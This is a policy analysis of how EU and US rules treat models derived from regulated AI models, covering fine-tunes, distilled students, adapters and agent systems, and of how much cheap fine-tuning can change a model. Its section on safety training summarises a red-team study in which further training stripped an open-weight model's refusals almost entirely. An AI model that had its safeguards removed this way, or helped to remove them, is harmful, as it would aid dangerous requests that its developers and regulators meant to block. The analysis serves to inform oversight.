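The draft would thus have covered B, a fairly modest fine-tune, but the final guidelines do not. D is no longer covered because the Commission raised the general-purpose threshold tenfold. It explained that the smaller models it had used to set the original figure came from academic and non-profit researchers, and so were not typical of the models the Act is meant to cover.

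The draft also applied fixed thresholds to a developer's own modifications, so enough extra training by its developer would have turned L into a distinct model. In the final version, the threshold for a new model applies only to downstream actors, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick.

The final guidelines have no equivalent to a useful rule in the draft. Under that rule, if the original model was below 10^25 FLOP and the modification took the combined total above it, the modifier became the provider of a model with systemic risk, so long as it could be expected to know the original's compute. The Commission reasoned that nobody would have assessed such a model for systemic risk before. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and an outsider modifies it using another 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, but the outsider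 added only 31% of the original compute, so it is not a provider under the one-third criterion. The original developer's model never exceeded 10^25. Unless the Commission steps in, neither of them has to assess the modified model for systemic risk.

A treaty could avoid this gap by using both a relative threshold for modifying listed models and a cumulative threshold for modifications that push an unlisted model above it.

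### Who answers for smaller changes?

Most modifications fall well below a third, and neither the Act nor the guidelines make clear who is responsible for them. In *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the law firm Orrick infers that the original provider is responsible. The Act does not require the modifier to tell the original provider anything, so Orrick advises providers to add to their licences reporting duties, audit rights, compensation for fines and limits on permitted changes.

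Contracts work less well for models that anyone can download. A licence that restricts modification generally does not count as open-source under the Act, so the provider loses its exemption from some of the documentation duties, though the Commission tolerates proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses. L's developer would have no exemption to lose, because the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, but it would have no practical way to audit thousands of anonymous downloaders.

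Orrick also sees an exception, based on the Blue Guide, under which someone who markets the modified model under their own name or trademark would be responsible instead of the original provider. If this exception is read broadly, the one-third rule would rarely matter, since people who publish fine-tunes usually give them new names.

Orrick points out that the guidelines also do not specify whether one modifier's successive changes are counted together, and recommends keeping a running total in case they are. The problem is worse with several modifiers. If four companies, one after another, each retrained L with 9 × 10^25 FLOP (30% of L's original training compute), the new training would total more compute than L's original training, but no company would have crossed the threshold alone.

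Critics disagree about whether the rules cover too little or too much. Orrick is concerned that they cover too little. A fine-tuned model can have different biases and risks from the original, and if nobody updates the documentation, the Act's transparency rules fail where the model has changed. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, has the opposite concern about companies that modify models for their own use. Recital 97 generally exempts these companies, but not if the model is essential to a service for others, affects people's rights or has systemic risk. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) argues that these conditions are so vague that a company could become a provider without meaning to, for example when a back-office model comes to support a product for customers. C's maker could not use the exemption, because the Commission presumes that C has systemic risk.

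Both criticisms have some force. The one-third threshold spares ordinary fine-tuners from paperwork, as intended, but it measures how much compute a modification used rather than how much it changed the model. This makes it a reasonable way to decide who should document new training data, but a much weaker way to decide whose model has become more dangerous.

A company can also become responsible for a model without modifying it. If L's developer clearly excludes distribution or use of L in the EU, and another company builds L into a product and sells that product there, the European Commission treats that company as L's provider.

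### Inheriting a safety assessment

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary set of commitments that providers can use to show compliance, allows a different kind of inheritance. Under its safety and security chapter, a provider can rely partly on the assessment of an earlier model, the "safe reference model", if the new one is "similarly safe or safer". The provider makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons.

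To qualify, the new model must not introduce any materially different way for the harm to occur. It must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. It must also have no known difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that would be likely to increase the risk. The provider needs enough information about the reference model to make these judgements. If the new model meets the conditions, the provider does not need the independent external evaluation that the Code otherwise expects for that risk.

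A quantised copy of L, made by L's developer, would probably qualify if L had passed its own assessment and the copy still refused the same requests. A version of B with its refusals removed would not qualify, even if its benchmark scores were identical to L's, because its safeguards had changed. C would not qualify if the extra training had raised its scores on dangerous tasks.

This test separates risky changes from harmless ones better than the one-third rule, because it considers how a small change affects safety. It also takes more work to apply, and it covers only companies that have signed the Code and already have duties for systemic risk. B's maker is not a provider, so it never has to make the comparison. A treaty list could combine this approach with inherited status. Derived models would be listed by default, and those shown to be no more dangerous than an assessed parent would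 need only a short check.

### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, the working products that contain models. A system is high-risk if it serves a sensitive purpose, such as screening job applicants, or is a safety component in certain regulated products. The provider of a high-risk system must check it against the Act's requirements (a "conformity assessment") before putting it on the market. If someone later makes a "substantial modification", the result counts as a new system and needs a new assessment. If someone other than the original provider makes the modification, they become the new system's provider, and the original provider generally must give them information and technical access.

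A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee or plan for it and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. There is no compute threshold, so someone can make a substantial modification without retraining anything. A system that keeps learning after release can change a good deal without being treated as new, as long as the changes stay within limits set in the original assessment.

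In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys a tool that ranks outside applicants for entry-level jobs, then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, gives it attendance and performance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Together these changes are probably substantial. It is less clear whether a change is substantial if the vendor only replaces the tool's general-purpose model with a newer one. That depends on whether the original assessment anticipated such a replacement, so providers have a reason to define their first assessment broadly.

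Another example is a hospital that connects four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates how risky an operation is for each patient, and others use that estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses and to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its system within a change plan it declared in advance, so the modification is probably not substantial. But the systems that use its risk scores were tested on scores with a slightly different meaning. The combined system may therefore have become less safe, even though no part counts as new.

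Products built on general-purpose models fit the rules badly because they often have no original assessment to compare against. For example, a company may give all its staff a general assistant, and someone in human resources may start using it to compare job candidates. CERRE finds it unclear when such use makes the company the provider of a high-risk system. It is also unclear who is responsible if an AI agent takes up a high-risk task on its own initiative, because the Act is worded as if a person decided what the system was for.

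CERRE recommends that routine updates should normally not count as substantial. As a possible safeguard, it suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to a large one. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which gave the think tank's project support or input, would all benefit from a lenient reading, but the periodic check would add to such companies' work, as CERRE acknowledges. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models have no such check, though the example of the four companies that each retrain L by 30% shows why one could be useful.

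This test depends on a system's purpose rather than on which model it uses. A recruitment tool built on L is high-risk because it screens applicants, and it would be equally high-risk if it used a weak, unlisted model. Precedents will take time to emerge. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, and those for AI safety components in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

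### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, including with fines. Its AI Office sent providers their first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* explains that the office prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers when those fail.

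No public decision appears to have applied the one-third criterion yet, and the Commission does not seem to have revised it. The Commission dates its guidelines to July 2025. Mayer Brown gives 2026 dates, which could suggest a new version, but the 10^23 FLOP threshold it describes is the one from July 2025. The first dispute may well concern a company's estimate of its compute, since a modifier just above the one-third threshold has an incentive to estimate that it is below it.

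## How have American rules drawn the line around derived models?

Some American bills and rules extend a covered model's status to models made from it, while others only add up the compute used to make each model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have extended status to copies and fine-tunes, and the first version of New York's RAISE Act would have extended it to some distilled models. The laws that California and New York eventually enacted add up compute. A federal export control of January 2025 did too, but it counted so much compute that almost anything made from a closed listed model would also have been listed.

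Several of these texts have dollar thresholds as well as compute thresholds, so testing models against them requires a price per operation. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act both set thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million, which works out to $1 per 10^18 operations. At that price, the new training costs about $10,000 for B, $120 million for C and $48,000 for D.

### California's "covered model derivative"

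The California Legislature passed SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), in August 2024. A "covered model" was one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, which would have included L. A "covered model derivative" was any of the following:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy with "post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning"
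- a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million
- a copy "combined with other software".

Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million, created a new covered model and became its developer.

The original developer had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor any derivative posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a mass-casualty attack. Before training began, the developer also had to explain how its tests would address later modifications by any means, including giving the model tools or removing its safeguards. But it had to be able to shut down only the derivatives it controlled. If L's developer had published the weights, it would not have needed a way to shut down other people's copies.

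The $10 million condition in the third item looks like a drafting error. At $1 per 10^18 operations, $10 million buys 10^25 operations, so the item covers only fine-tunes between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25. Under a literal reading, an untouched copy of L is a derivative, and so is a copy fine-tuned for $20 million, but B, which was fine-tuned for $10,000, is not. If the price of computing fell by more than two-thirds, the item would cover nothing, because 3 × 10^25 operations would cost less than $10 million.

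The bill's history suggests that nobody intended this. The law firm Foley (2024) summarised the July version as covering copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations, and mentioned no minimum cost. Amendments in August added the dollar figure to protect small fine-tuners. According to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would not be a "developer" and would have no obligations. Protecting them required the figure only in the definition of a covered model, but it also appears in the definition of a derivative. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, read the bill as making the original developer responsible for cheap fine-tunes, which is presumably what the drafters wanted. A prosecutor could also have argued that B became a derivative as soon as someone built it into an application, since it was then a copy combined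 with other software.

For large modifications of L, SB 1047 was stricter than the EU's one-third rule. Its threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations is a tenth of L's training compute, so the four companies in the earlier example that each stay just under the EU's threshold would all have become developers. As in the EU, though, only a modifier's own compute counted toward the threshold. The August amendments made this explicit because someone who downloads an open model may not know how much fine-tuning others have done.

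The fourth item, on copies combined with other software, covers F, the agent system that calls L. F's maker would have had no duties, since it trained nothing, but L's developer would have had to consider what such systems might do. The California Legislature limited this duty by excluding harm from a combination to which the covered model "did not materially contribute". L's developer would therefore not have been responsible for the other actions of an agent that used L only to format its emails.

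The bill would not have applied to D, because D is not a copy of L and its own training was too small to make it a covered model. In his September 2024 veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

### The 2025 export control on model weights

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The framework added entry 4E091 to the American control list, covering "'parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations'". Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 partner destinations could have exported these parameters, or weights, under an exception to the licence requirement. Other exporters would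 have needed a licence, which the government would normally have refused. The entry did not cover weights that their developer had published.

The count of operations included pre-training and "any subsequent training, such as fine-tuning". If L is closed, B's total is therefore 3.0001 × 10^26 operations and C's is 4.2 × 10^26, and both are controlled. The rule did not need to define a derivative because each model's total included the compute used to train its ancestor.

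#### Counting the teacher's training

A technical note extended the same method to distillation. It applied if more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model. The exporter then had to count the compute used to generate the data and, if the teacher's weights were unpublished, the compute used to train the teacher as well. For D, this gives

4.8 × 10^22 + 2 × 10^24 + 3 × 10^26 ≈ 3.02 × 10^26.

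D is therefore a controlled item, even though it has only 8 billion parameters and cost $48,000 to train. The EU's method leaves out the last and largest of these three terms.

To prevent some evasion, the note treated different checkpoints and fine-tunes of one teacher as a single model, so D's maker could not have stayed below 10% by taking some answers from L and others from B. If a model had several closed teachers, the exporter counted the training of only the largest. Each operation counted only once, so totals did not grow artificially when models in the same family trained each other.

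The 10% line was still crude. If 9% of D's training had used L's answers, its total would have been 4.8 × 10^22. At 11%, it would have been more than 3 × 10^26, over six thousand times as much. The student's abilities also made no difference under the note. A spam filter that learned mainly from L's unpublished answers would have been controlled. D would not have been controlled if its maker had first published all the training text.

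#### The allowance for open-weight models

The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted people to be able to fine-tune published models and keep the results private. The control list entry therefore excluded models derived from published ones unless the additional training exceeded the higher of 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the operations needed to match the most advanced published model. The rule's preamble instead gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25.

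The 25% was a share of the compute needed to match the best published model in the world, so the allowance would have grown as open models improved. The EU's third is a share of the compute behind the model being modified. Suppose L is the best published model and matching it takes 3 × 10^26 operations. The allowance is then 7.5 × 10^25 operations. B is far below that, so it is not controlled. C is above it, so its maker needs a licence to export C unless it publishes the weights. D is not controlled either, because an exporter does not count the compute used to train a published teacher.

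Progress in open models would also have taken closed models off the list, because the entry excluded any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model. If that threshold rose to 4 × 10^26 operations, a closed L would drop off the list, as would B and D, but C would remain because its total is 4.2 × 10^26. This exclusion was the only general way an unpublished derivative of a closed listed model could lose its status. Pruning L into a simple email sorter would not have taken it off the list, since the smaller model would keep L's full operation count.

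#### Weights made abroad

The entry covered weights produced outside the United States if their maker used advanced chips or servers that were subject to American export rules. This was a version of the foreign direct product rule that treated computing hardware as the production equipment. Under a note to the entry, a foreign model remained covered if someone further trained or modified it through "fine-tuning, quantization, or other techniques". The hardware used for the later work made no difference, so a company could not have removed a model trained on controlled chips from American jurisdiction by fine-tuning it on other chips.

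The Bureau said it was placing no new restrictions on applications or programming interfaces, so a foreign company could have built F and sent its requests to L over the internet without a licence. The company would have needed a licence to receive L's weights, unless it qualified for the exception.

#### Withdrawal

Companies never had to comply with the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, the Commerce Department announced it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The June 2026 letters applied only to Anthropic, so no general control on model weights appears to have replaced the rule.

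Those letters did affect systems like F. While Mythos and Fable were switched off, any agent system that relied on them stopped working or had to use another model, whether or not the system itself was a controlled item.

### California's second attempt

California enacted a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish information about their models and report serious incidents, but does not forbid them to release a dangerous model. The law, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with "computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The total includes computing power used for the original training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other ..." by the developer.

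SB 53 has no separate category for derived models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reads the threshold as applying to the total computing power used for initial training and later changes. On that reading, B is a frontier model because its total includes L's training. But the duties fall on a "frontier developer", defined as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. B's maker used 10^22 operations, so it apparently has no duties. C's maker used 1.2 × 10^26, which meets the threshold even without L's training.

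California's threshold for an outsider modifying L is therefore 10^26 operations, which happens to equal the EU's threshold of one third of the original model's training compute. Someone modifying a model trained with 3 × 10^27 FLOP could use 10^27 before becoming a provider in the EU, but California's threshold would still be 10^26.

*New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, points out that counting later training can take a model over the threshold of 10^26 operations when its pre-training did not. For example, pre-training might use 9 × 10^25 operations and reinforcement learning another 2 × 10^25, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. A company that does both is a frontier developer. If a different company does the reinforcement learning, the total is the same but neither company has used 10^26 operations, so apparently neither is a frontier developer.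 The EU guidelines have a similar gap. Cooley advises companies that retrain frontier models to check whether the law applies to them.

The developer of a frontier model must publish a new transparency report before releasing a "substantially modified version" of it. The law sets no threshold for a substantial modification, but large developers, those with annual revenue of over $500 million, must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. L's developer could therefore treat its own version of B as a minor update if this was consistent with the framework it wrote.

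SB 53 does not mention distillation. D is far below the compute threshold, even counting the compute L used to generate its training data. F's maker is not a frontier developer either, because it has trained nothing. L's developer must publish its report when it makes L available for others to use or combine with software, but does not have to publish a separate one for each product those others build.

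### New York's distillation clause

New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations for more than $100 million. It also covered any model "produced by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million.

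The act defined knowledge distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". The clause therefore covered a student only if it had learned from a listed model, was about as capable as its teacher, and cost more than a set minimum to train. D's training cost about a hundredth of that minimum. Generating its training data cost roughly another $2 million at the same price, but the act counted only the final training run. A student with 100 billion parameters would have needed more than 8 trillion training tokens to exceed the minimum.

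The clause had other limits too:

- It did not cover a student as large as its teacher.
- It covered only one generation, because the teacher had to qualify through its own training compute and cost. Someone could have distilled a covered student again and produced an uncovered one.
- The duties applied only to a "large developer", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A company whose only frontier model was a $6 million student would have had a covered model but no duties.

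The clause would mainly have affected companies that were already training the largest models and then distilled smaller ones from them. It would have done little about an outsider who copied L's abilities cheaply.

The act was less clear about fine-tunes. It didn't specify whether the 10^26 operations included the training of earlier models that a fine-tune was built on, and it measured cost by the "final training run". If B's fine-tuning counts as its final run, B cost $10,000 and is not covered. C is covered because its new training is enough on its own.

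New York soon dropped the distillation clause. The governor had signed the original act on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate (2026) bill repealed the earlier text and adopted California's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer almost word for word. Cooley confirms that the clause is gone, so the act now treats derived models as SB 53 does. Companies that only host others' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers, as DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires the regulator to publish a list of large developers, rather than models, that have filed disclosure statements.

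### The same cases under each text

| Case | SB 1047 (vetoed) | 2025 export control, with L closed (withdrawn) | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | Original RAISE Act (replaced) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: small fine-tune | Probably meant to be a derivative, but the wording is defective | Controlled | Above the threshold, but its maker has no duties | Probably not covered |
| C: long continued training | New covered model; its maker is the developer | Controlled | Covered; its maker is a frontier developer | Covered; its maker is a large developer |
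| D: distilled student | Not covered | Controlled | Not covered | Not covered, because its training cost too little |
| F: agent system calling L | Derivative; L's developer is responsible | Calls to L are free, but exporting L's weights needs a licence | L is covered; F's maker has no duties | L is covered; F's maker has no duties |

Adding up compute had opposite results under the export control and the state laws because they attach duties to different things. The export control applied to the weights, whoever held them, so including L's 3 × 10^26 operations in a descendant's total made the descendant controlled. California and New York regulate people who have done a large amount of training, so B's inherited compute makes B a frontier model but doesn't make its maker a frontier developer. Treaty drafters who copied only the definition of a model from one of these laws could end up with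 a very different rule from the one they intended.

Of the four, only SB 1047 expressly kept L's developer responsible for what outsiders made by modifying L. That gave the developer a reason to consider, before releasing the weights, how easily someone could remove L's safeguards. It also made the developer answerable for the work of people it might never have heard of, though it only had to take reasonable care.

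California's SB 53 acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and require further legislation. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered, which is difficult when coverage depends on how much compute someone used.

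## How much can a little fine-tuning change a model?

The amount of fine-tuning a model receives is a poor guide to what it will do afterwards. A run costing a few tens of dollars has nearly doubled a model's score on a hard mathematics competition, and OpenAI has shown that further training can remove almost all of a model's refusals. Compute thresholds such as the EU's one-third rule are based on the assumption that a small training run makes a small change, which is probably true of most fine-tunes but not all.

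### Why fine-tuning is cheap

Pre-training gives a model most of its knowledge and many abilities that it shows only some of the time. A model trained on both careful and careless solutions to algebra problems can produce either kind. Fine-tuning can make the careful kind more common with far less data than it would take to teach algebra from scratch.

Developers fine-tune in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict example answers token by token. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts each problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes the successful ones more likely. RL supplies very little information. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that a right-or-wrong grade provides about one bit per attempt. One of its experiments used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so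 the grades totaled about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes.

Because so little has to change, a fine-tuner doesn't need to adjust every weight separately. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix, or rectangular table of weights:

W′ = W + γBA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. (These are matrices, not cases A and B.) The constant γ scales the correction, and the fine-tuner chooses r, the rank. B and A are thin, but their product is the same size as W. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the counts are:

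- Full fine-tuning: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 trained numbers
- LoRA with rank 16: 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, or 1/128 as many
- LoRA with rank 1: 4,096 + 4,096 = 8,192, or 1/2,048 as many.

Applying rank-1 LoRA to all of Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, means training about 3 million numbers. Thinking Machines found that this was enough to match full fine-tuning in RL. In supervised fine-tuning, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but did worse when the dataset exceeded the correction's capacity. LoRA therefore suits case B, the small fine-tune of L, better than case C, the long continued training.

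LoRA reduces compute much less than it reduces the number of trained parameters, because the computer still has to run the whole model on every token and trace errors back through it. LoRA skips only the calculation of a change to each frozen weight, which is roughly two of the usual six operations per weight. B's maker could therefore train on the same data and truthfully report about a third less compute.

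With this method, a fine-tuner can also publish the correction as a separate file, called an adapter, which contains none of L's weights and is useless without them. Anyone who already has L can turn it into B by downloading the adapter. A list drafted to cover only complete sets of weights would miss that file.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports using reinforcement learning to train a correction to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's weights that had only 13 parameters, or 26 bytes. This raised the model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%. Full fine-tuning reached 55.2%, so the 13 parameters achieved about two-thirds of the gain. Supervised fine-tuning did much worse with so few parameters.

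Morris and colleagues' headline result, 91% on the school-level maths problems in GSM8K, is less impressive than it looks. The text gives the model's score before fine-tuning as 76%, but the results table gives 88.2%, and lists 76.0% for a smaller model. They also suggest that Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems. That would support the general point that most of the ability must already have been in the model, since 26 bytes cannot hold much mathematics.

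### What small training runs have added

The best-known early example is *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, January 2025), which fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with worked answers written by one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) prices at a few tens of dollars. On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the model went from 8 correct answers to 15. It reached 17 when the researchers also made it write out more reasoning before answering.

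An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second in this kind of training, so the run used no more than 16 × 1,560 seconds × 10^15 ≈ 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP. Because L has about 31 times as many parameters, the same training on L would take at most 8 × 10^20 FLOP, about a twelfth of B's budget and less than a hundred-thousandth of the EU's threshold for modifying L.

The choice of examples mattered more than the number. Training on all 59,000 candidate questions was not substantially better than training on the chosen 1,000, but choosing 1,000 by cruder methods lowered the competition score by around 30% on average. Two runs with almost the same compute can therefore produce very different models.

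By 2026, researchers were using modest additional training to get models to solve much harder problems. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (Li, Zhan et al., 2026) describes SU-01, which was built from a model that was already good at science. That model has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion on each token. The researchers fine-tuned it on 338,000 examples of solving problems, checking proofs and repairing them, then ran 200 steps of RL. SU-01 scored above the bronze-medal line on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and it reached the gold-medal line with extra software that had it check and revise its own proofs.

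If every example was as long as the limit allowed and the model trained on them all four times, the supervised stage took about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, a fiftieth of B's budget. That figure excludes the RL and the compute the DeepSeek model used to write the examples, though some of SU-01's gains, like s1's, presumably came from imitating a stronger model.

Fine-tuning a smaller model can cost even less. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes a project that used RL with LoRA to substantially improve the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about $9.

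These are selected successes, and most fine-tunes have more modest aims, such as getting a model to follow a company's house style. Fine-tuning can also make a model worse. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on the same 200 search problems, one with RL and one by imitating expert solutions. They tested both on 100 new problems that each required two linked searches, allowing 64 attempts. The original model solved 77, the RL copy 81 and the imitation-trained copy 73. These differences are small, but the amount of training data would not have predicted whether a copy would improve or get worse.

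### Does the original model set a ceiling?

Defenders of compute thresholds can point to studies suggesting that fine-tuning mainly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning (RL), counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The RL-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the original models caught up and then did better when given tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter original solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts.

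In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied what reinforcement learning (RL) had changed inside a small Qwen model. RL had mostly strengthened internal signals for formatting, such as breaks between steps and markers around the final answer. When the researchers added those signals to the original model, they recovered around 80% of the improvement without changing any weights. In a related model, they found 29 problems that it answered correctly by default only after RL, but the original could solve each of them within 64 attempts.

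If every attempt at a problem fails, they all get the same score and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports that a model learns a new action only after that action has succeeded in enough groups of attempts, and that researchers can calculate before training how many groups are needed.

But further training can raise the limit of what a model can do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes giving a model a little help from a teacher on selected problems, so that some attempts succeeded and RL could continue from there. Du and colleagues themselves found a modest gain in reasoning, not just formatting, after 2,000 more training steps. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) covers a coding model that the software company built from another developer's model. Both the model's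 average score and its best score over several attempts rose during RL. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of this dispute, concludes that the outcome depends on how close the original model is to succeeding at the task.

Because of the ceiling, a cheap fine-tuning run is unlikely to bring a weak model up to L's level, which is a good reason to leave most fine-tunes of weak models alone. But the ceiling gives little reason to exempt fine-tunes of L. If L is listed because of what it can do, a fine-tune that stays below L's ceiling may still be as dangerous.

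Reliability can also matter as much as new ability. Suppose L gets a laboratory procedure right once in 64 attempts, and its user can't tell which attempt is right. A fine-tune that gets it right most of the time shows no gain on the many-attempts measure, but it is far more useful to that user. Reliability matters less for tasks like hacking, where a user can often try each answer.

### What happens to safety training

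In August 2025, before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to produce the most dangerous version of it that an outsider could make. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with good technical skills and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. At the price used earlier for American rules, $1 per 10^18 FLOP, that budget buys between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, which is between a hundredth and a tenth of the EU's threshold for modifying L.

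Further training brought the model's refusals of unsafe requests close to zero while preserving its general abilities. Its scores on biology tests also rose substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer and partly because the researchers had trained it to use a web browser. Training it for hacking improved its scores on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error, and none of the other methods the researchers tried for hacking added more than four percentage points.

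OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers judged that the fine-tuned model had not reached "High" capability in biology or hacking. In biology, "High" means that a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The fine-tuned model generally scored below o3, an OpenAI model whose weights were not public, although the two scored about the same on a set of external biology tests.

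The study suggests that removing a model's refusals is much easier than giving it new dangerous skills. But OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively with the same RL methods, so the model had less to gain from further training than a more lightly trained one might. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools simple. OpenAI also had an interest in a reassuring result because it wanted to release the model. Such a result for a 2025 model is weak evidence about L, which might already be above the "High" level before anyone modifies it.

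Derived models therefore can't be relied on to inherit safety training. People often remove it deliberately, and Wallace and colleagues note that "uncensored" versions of many open models are already public. Others may weaken it by accident. Li and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on narrow data, or stopping too early, can substantially damage abilities that a model gained in earlier training. Zhai and colleagues' imitator solved three of the linked-search problems that the original couldn't, but failed seven that the original could. Neither group measured refusals, but models also learn to refuse in earlier training, and fine-tuning on, say, tax questions does nothing to maintain that behavior.

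### How often would developers cross a one-third line?

Training after pre-training used to take a small part of the total compute. It now takes much more, mainly because in reinforcement learning a model has to generate long attempts before it can learn from them. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of improvement came from later training alone. If so, they would all be versions of the same model under the Commission's view that a model's life starts with its large pre-training run.

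Developers usually report later training as a share of total training, whereas the EU's one-third threshold is a fraction of the original training. A share s of the total equals s ÷ (1 − s) of the original, so later training reaches the threshold when it makes up 25% of the total.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) gives reinforcement learning's share of all compute in one open developer's pipeline. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates the most efficient share for very small models and finds that it rises with model size. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes a Cursor executive as saying that only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from Kimi K2.5. Composer 2.5, the next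 version, started from the same base, and Cursor says 85% of the compute was its own.

| Source | Training | Share of total | Relative to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* | RL in one developer's pipeline | 17% | 20% |
| *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* | Most efficient RL share, 50 million parameters | About 20% | 25% |
| Same | Most efficient RL share, 680 million parameters | About 28% | 39% |
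| eWeek | Cursor's training of Composer 2 | About 75% | 300% |
| Cursor | Cursor's training of Composer 2.5 | 85% | 570% |

Some of these figures may overstate the share of FLOP. The 17% is a share of chip-hours, and Epoch AI, a research group, assumes that RL uses 5–20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15–35% for pre-training. At the midpoints, an hour of RL involves half as many operations as an hour of pre-training, so 17% of the hours is about 9% of the FLOP.

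Composer 2 would exceed the one-third threshold either way. If Cursor's figure is also in chip-hours, and RL was as inefficient relative to pre-training as those ranges allow, Cursor's additions would still come to 3 ÷ 7, or 43%, of the original compute. The Commission may be right that few modifications reach a third, but at least one widely used commercial product now does.

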